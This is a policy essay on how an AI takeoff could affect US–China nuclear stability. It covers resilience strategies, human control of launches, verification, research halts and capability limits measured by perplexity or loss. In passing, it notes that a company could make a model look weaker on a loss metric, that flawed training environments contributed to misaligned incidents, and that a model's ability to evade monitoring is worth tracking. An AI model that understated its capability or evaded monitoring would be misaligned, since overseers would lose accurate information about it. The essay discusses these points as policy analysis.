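The safest measures let leaders wait before deciding whether to launch. In Arms Control Today's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association urges nuclear powers to move away from plans for prompt retaliation. A country with secure submarines could give up launching its silo missiles on warning and still deter an attack. Its leaders would be much less willing to do so if a takeoff had just made those submarines easier to find, so governments have a better chance of making this change before a takeoff than during one.

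### Two strategies based on resilience

RAND published the AGI Rideout strategy by Frelinger and Mueller in April 2026. It aims to avoid strategic disaster whatever course AI takes and to leave future leaders as many options as possible, rather than to win the race to AGI or slow it down. In nuclear planning, riding out an attack means absorbing it before retaliating. Frelinger and Mueller similarly want the American AI industry to be resilient enough to withstand disruption. They also want the United States to develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons as those weapons change.

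Under Mazarr's alternative, Resilient Equilibrium, the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress. They could cooperate against shared dangers, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. The United States would show that it did not intend to use new AI capabilities to subjugate others, gather as much intelligence as possible on foreign AI programs, and keep investing to avoid falling decisively behind. Most importantly, it would make itself resilient by hiding, dispersing and hardening its AI facilities, protecting essential infrastructure, and preparing society to keep functioning when systems are damaged.

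Mazarr compares this to the secure retaliatory forces of the Cold War, which made a first strike pointless. The comparison is only partly right. A hidden submarine protects a country's ability to retaliate, which need not worry a rival with no plans to attack, but a hardened data center also protects its owner's ability to pull ahead. A rival counting on sabotage as a last resort might act before the hardening was finished, which is why supporters of MAIM want to limit hardening. Intelligence work can cause similar fears, because access that lets spies watch a training run may also let them damage it.

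Mazarr accepts that promises alone would not overcome the distrust between the two countries. In a gradual transition, they could build trust by keeping small promises first. In a one-year takeoff, a government might think it had only weeks left to stop its rival, and a promise would be easy to break. Mazarr argues that his strategy has "shock absorbers" for moments like this. Any resilience a country had already built would still help. But AGI Rideout depends less on a rival's promises, so it seems the better starting point for a government that takes a fast takeoff seriously. Its weak point is the plan to counter new weapons, because those weapons might change faster than the lagging country could study them.

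Resilience may also reduce the incentive to race. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that countries should judge AI by the benefits left after accidents, misuse and disruption. Suppose advanced AI produces 100 units of benefit a year for each of two countries. One gets it two years earlier but loses 40 units a year to these problems, while the other loses 20. The slower country catches up in total net benefits eight years after the first country's breakthrough, and leads from then on. A government that believed this would have less reason to sacrifice resilience for speed, but the argument fails if the first country can use its two-year lead to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

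### Keeping people in control of nuclear decisions

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping may have gone beyond the 2024 Biden–Xi agreement on human control of nuclear launches when they met in Shenzhen in November 2026. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent described an understanding that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. According to Voice of America, no written statement released after the talks included this understanding. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) adds that neither side has explained how it will work. Being "involved" could mean approving every strike or approving a general plan months earlier.

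Such understandings are a useful start because they are quick to reach and threaten nobody. Perry World House thinks AI in nuclear systems may offer more room for cooperation than other nuclear issues or other uses of AI. Companies have already published some of their standards and testing practices, so negotiators could refer to them without exposing secret programs. But governments like to keep their options open while a technology is new, and they have not yet formally committed to renouncing autonomous launch.

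Kimball considers the principle of human control necessary but not sufficient, because governments have not agreed on how to define it or how to hold each other to it. He wants the main nuclear powers to commit to it formally, ideally in a binding agreement. He also proposes technical talks on automated "firebreaks", which would stop AI-enabled actions that could lead to nuclear escalation. For example, a command system might hold an AI-generated recommendation to raise the alert level until two officers had checked the evidence behind it.

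A firebreak might delay a necessary response as well as a mistaken one. Neither country would let the other inspect its command software closely, so each would have to rely mainly on the other's interest in not starting a war by accident. A pledge about nuclear orders would also not address other dangers. Kimball warns, for instance, that autonomous weapons could hit sites connected with nuclear forces and provoke retaliation.

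### A channel for explaining accidents

CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the United States and China agreed at a September summit in Washington to create a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications. The summit produced no major breakthroughs, but analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

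The channel could be valuable if an AI agent broke into a military network by accident, but only if the two sides exchanged evidence as well as denials. Suppose Chinese officials think there is a 50 percent chance that an intrusion from the United States was deliberate. A denial should not change that estimate, because the American government would deny intent either way. Now suppose an innocent government could always produce convincing technical records, while a guilty one could forge them only 30 percent of the time. After seeing such records, Chinese officials should lower their estimate to 23 percent.

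The two governments should agree before an incident on which records they would exchange if one happened. The records might reveal how the agent worked, so officials would be tempted to withhold them in a crisis. Such a channel could operate within hours, so it is one of the few joint measures that could help in a very fast takeoff. It would not reassure a government whose fears about its rival were correct.

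### Why might the leading country refuse limits?

At the September summit, Xi urged AI safeguards while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Other motives were probably involved, but these positions fit how a limit would affect each country. Suppose American AI stands at 100 on some scale, Chinese AI stands at 80, and both improve by 10 points every six months. A limit of 110 would stop the United States after six months but would not affect China for 18 months. China would close the whole gap during the year in between.

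A leading country might still accept a limit if it feared losing control of more powerful AI. This kind of shared risk made cooperation possible in Root's model. The country might also accept a limit if it expected to lose its lead anyway, as the United States soon did with multiple-warhead missiles.

The country that is behind in AI could also offer something in return. China, for example, would have its own reasons to refuse a freeze on nuclear warheads, since its stockpile is about a sixth the size of America's. An agreement that limited both American AI and Chinese warheads might be easier to accept than either limit alone, though much harder to negotiate.

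The best argument for keeping a lead is that the leader can slow down without falling behind. A country that is two years ahead can spend a year on safety and still be ahead. IFP makes a version of this argument, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), supports coordination with China on safety while keeping export controls. However, a rival cannot know that the leader will use its extra time for safety.

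A treaty could cap missile interceptors, as the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did, and satellites can count their silos. But better software could make each interceptor more effective without violating the cap. If each interceptor hits 55 percent of the time, a country with 100 could fire four at each of 25 warheads and have a 96 percent chance of stopping each one. If AI raised the hit rate to 90 percent, the country could fire two at each of 50 warheads and have a 99 percent chance of stopping each one. The treaty would therefore need regular reviews and perhaps limits on testing. American plans for Golden Dome make any such treaty unlikely for now.

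Sensors are harder to limit because civilian ships and ocean scientists use similar equipment. Navies could instead agree to keep attack submarines and underwater drones out of certain patrol areas. This would suit Russia and China better than the United States, because Russian and Chinese missile submarines stay near home.

A fixed limit on computing power would weaken as software improved. Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithms have recently become six times as efficient each year. At that rate, the same chips would do 36 times as much work after two years, and the limit would have to fall by 83 percent a year to hold capability steady. Software would probably improve more slowly under a limit, since researchers would have fewer chips for experiments, but negotiators could not assume it would stop improving.

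### What would verification need?

Inspectors would have to know where the chips were, determine what they were being used for and detect a violation early enough for the other country to respond. Determining their use could expose secrets, the problem Vaynman and Volpe raised in the volume by Kreps and colleagues.

The chance of finding a violation at a declared site depends partly on how often inspectors visit. Suppose a country declares 200 data centers and uses five of them for forbidden research. Inspectors who check 20 at random each month, and always recognize a violation, have a 41 percent chance of finding at least one of the five in the first month. The chance rises to 80 percent after three months and 96 percent after six. That rate of detection might be good enough if cheating took years to give the country an advantage, but not if it took four months.

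Random visits to declared sites would never find an undeclared one, so governments would have to look for unexplained electricity use, follow chip shipments and protect people who reported violations. IFP recommends that American intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor a rival's computing power without its cooperation, and that export officials track where American chips go. These steps would help even without a treaty, but a rival might suspect that the agencies were choosing targets for sabotage.

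Perry World House sees armed forces' slow adoption of AI as a point in favor of agreements. That slowness would help more with limits on command systems and missile defenses than with a research halt, because a company might use a better algorithm on the day it discovers it.

### Could the two countries agree to a halt?

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues for stopping AI research and development as soon as possible. Lifland belongs to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects AI to become extremely dangerous if companies keep racing. The group thinks an American pause would gain time and show China that the United States was serious about negotiating an international slowdown. If talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume, but as slowly as they could without losing to China.

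Amodei considers halting AI development infeasible and undesirable. He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects great benefits from the technology, and he thinks companies can build it safely. He supports slowing down enough for them to do that.

Much of the disagreement is about how long safety research will take. Amodei has written that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. An American slowdown might fit within that lead if making advanced AI safe takes another six months, but if it takes five years, the lead would run out in the first year and only an agreement with China could cover the other four. Lifland expects safety research to need many years. Nobody can reliably measure how much safety work remains, so it is hard to justify either Amodei's confidence or any particular number of years.

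A halt would help nuclear stability mainly if governments used the time to protect their forces. It could become more dangerous the longer it lasted if both countries kept installing chips, as in Gan's model of a pause. A halt would therefore have to limit new data centers as well as research, and inspectors would have to be in place before it began. Negotiating and testing these arrangements within a one-year takeoff would be almost impossible, but governments could prepare the inspection methods now without agreeing to a halt.

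### Slowing the leading companies

Companies have begun to slow parts of their own work. In November 2026, Anthropic delayed the main training stage of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment (how reliably the model acts as its developers intend). In the announcement, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

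The AI Futures Project's model put the median delay in dangerous capabilities at only two to three days, though Lifland thought this was slightly too low. The delay is much shorter than six weeks because researchers can keep improving their algorithms while a training run is on hold, so the model they eventually train will be better than the one they would have trained in November.

A waiting period between finishing a model and using it for further AI research would interrupt the feedback loop more directly. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, and Amodei proposes that legislation require 60 to 90 days at first. The AI Futures Project estimated the median effects:

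| Measure | Delay until AI automates all AI research | Delay until AI automates nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait throughout the takeoff | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait, starting in January 2027 | about 2 months | about 3.5–5 months |

These figures come from one group's model, and Lifland says they are highly uncertain. The estimate for the longer wait also generously assumes that the wait would apply to every small improvement in an AI model. Even so, a delay of a few months could be enough to hide missile trucks or send more submarines to sea, though it would be far too short to replace a submarine fleet. If only American companies waited, a delay of 3.5 to 5 months would use up 29 to 83 percent of an American lead of 6 to 12 months.

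OpenAI has proposed limits that depend on what a model can do. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want companies to agree on such limits and to have safeguards in place before passing each one. To measure progress, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, suggests perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text:

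perplexity = exp(−(1/N) · Σ ln pᵢ)

Here N is the number of words or word fragments in the text, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the one that came next. If the model gave each of them a probability of one quarter, its perplexity would be 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. Lower perplexity means better prediction. Training loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so the two rank models in the same order.

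Pachocki published OpenAI's figures even though they showed competitors where the company stood. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic welcomed this and published his company's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), but he objected to basing a limit on loss. Loss measures only pretraining, the first stage of training, and misses what models learn later through reinforcement learning. Kaplan's examples, reported by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (ifeng) in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), compare OpenAI models. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

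Kaplan also argued that a company could, with almost no effort, make its loss look worse without making the model weaker. And a limit on pretraining alone would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misaligned behavior. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training environments contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would track loss alongside a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

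His objections are strong, especially against an agreement between rival governments, which would have more reason to cheat than companies that share a concern about safety. His broader set of measures is harder to manipulate but harder for a foreign government to check. Neither proposal would directly test whether a model could help find submarines or break into a command network. The published figures could still give other governments a rough idea of how quickly American AI was advancing.

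### Four measures under two timetables

Suppose a rival starts developing a way to find a country's hidden nuclear weapons. The method becomes usable after one year in a fast transition and after ten years in a slow one. In both cases, the country takes a year to recognize the threat and another 12 years to replace the vulnerable weapons. If it does nothing else, its weapons are exposed for 12 years in the fast case and three in the slow case.

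The table shows the effects of four measures. Including AI experts in nuclear planning would cut the time to recognize the threat to three months. Preparing countermeasures in advance would give adequate protection a year after recognition. A waiting period for new models would delay the threat by four months, and a verified halt would delay it by three years.

| Measure | Window if the threat takes one year | Window if it takes ten years | Could it alarm a rival? |
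|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 years | 3 years | No |
| AI experts in nuclear planning | 11 years, 3 months | 2 years, 3 months | Hardly |
| Prepared countermeasures | 1 year | None, with 8 years to spare | A little, if fielded in a crisis |
| Waiting period for new models | 11 years, 8 months | 2 years, 8 months | No |
| Verified three-year halt | 9 years | None, with no time to spare | Yes, if inspectors suspect cheating |
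| The first three measures together | None, with 1 month to spare | None, with 9 years to spare | A little |

Neither AI experts nor a waiting period achieves much alone in the fast case, because replacing the weapons takes so long. If the defender has already prepared countermeasures, the same few months are enough to end its vulnerability. However, the waiting period helps only if it applies to the country developing the threat, so an American law would delay an American threat to China but not a Chinese threat to the United States.

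The result also depends on the countermeasures working against the new method. If they fail, the combined measures leave a window of almost 11 years in the fast case. A government could reduce that risk by preparing several unrelated countermeasures and regularly testing them against its own best AI. If it can afford only one of the four measures, it should choose prepared countermeasures, because they shorten the window most on both timetables and do not need a rival's consent.
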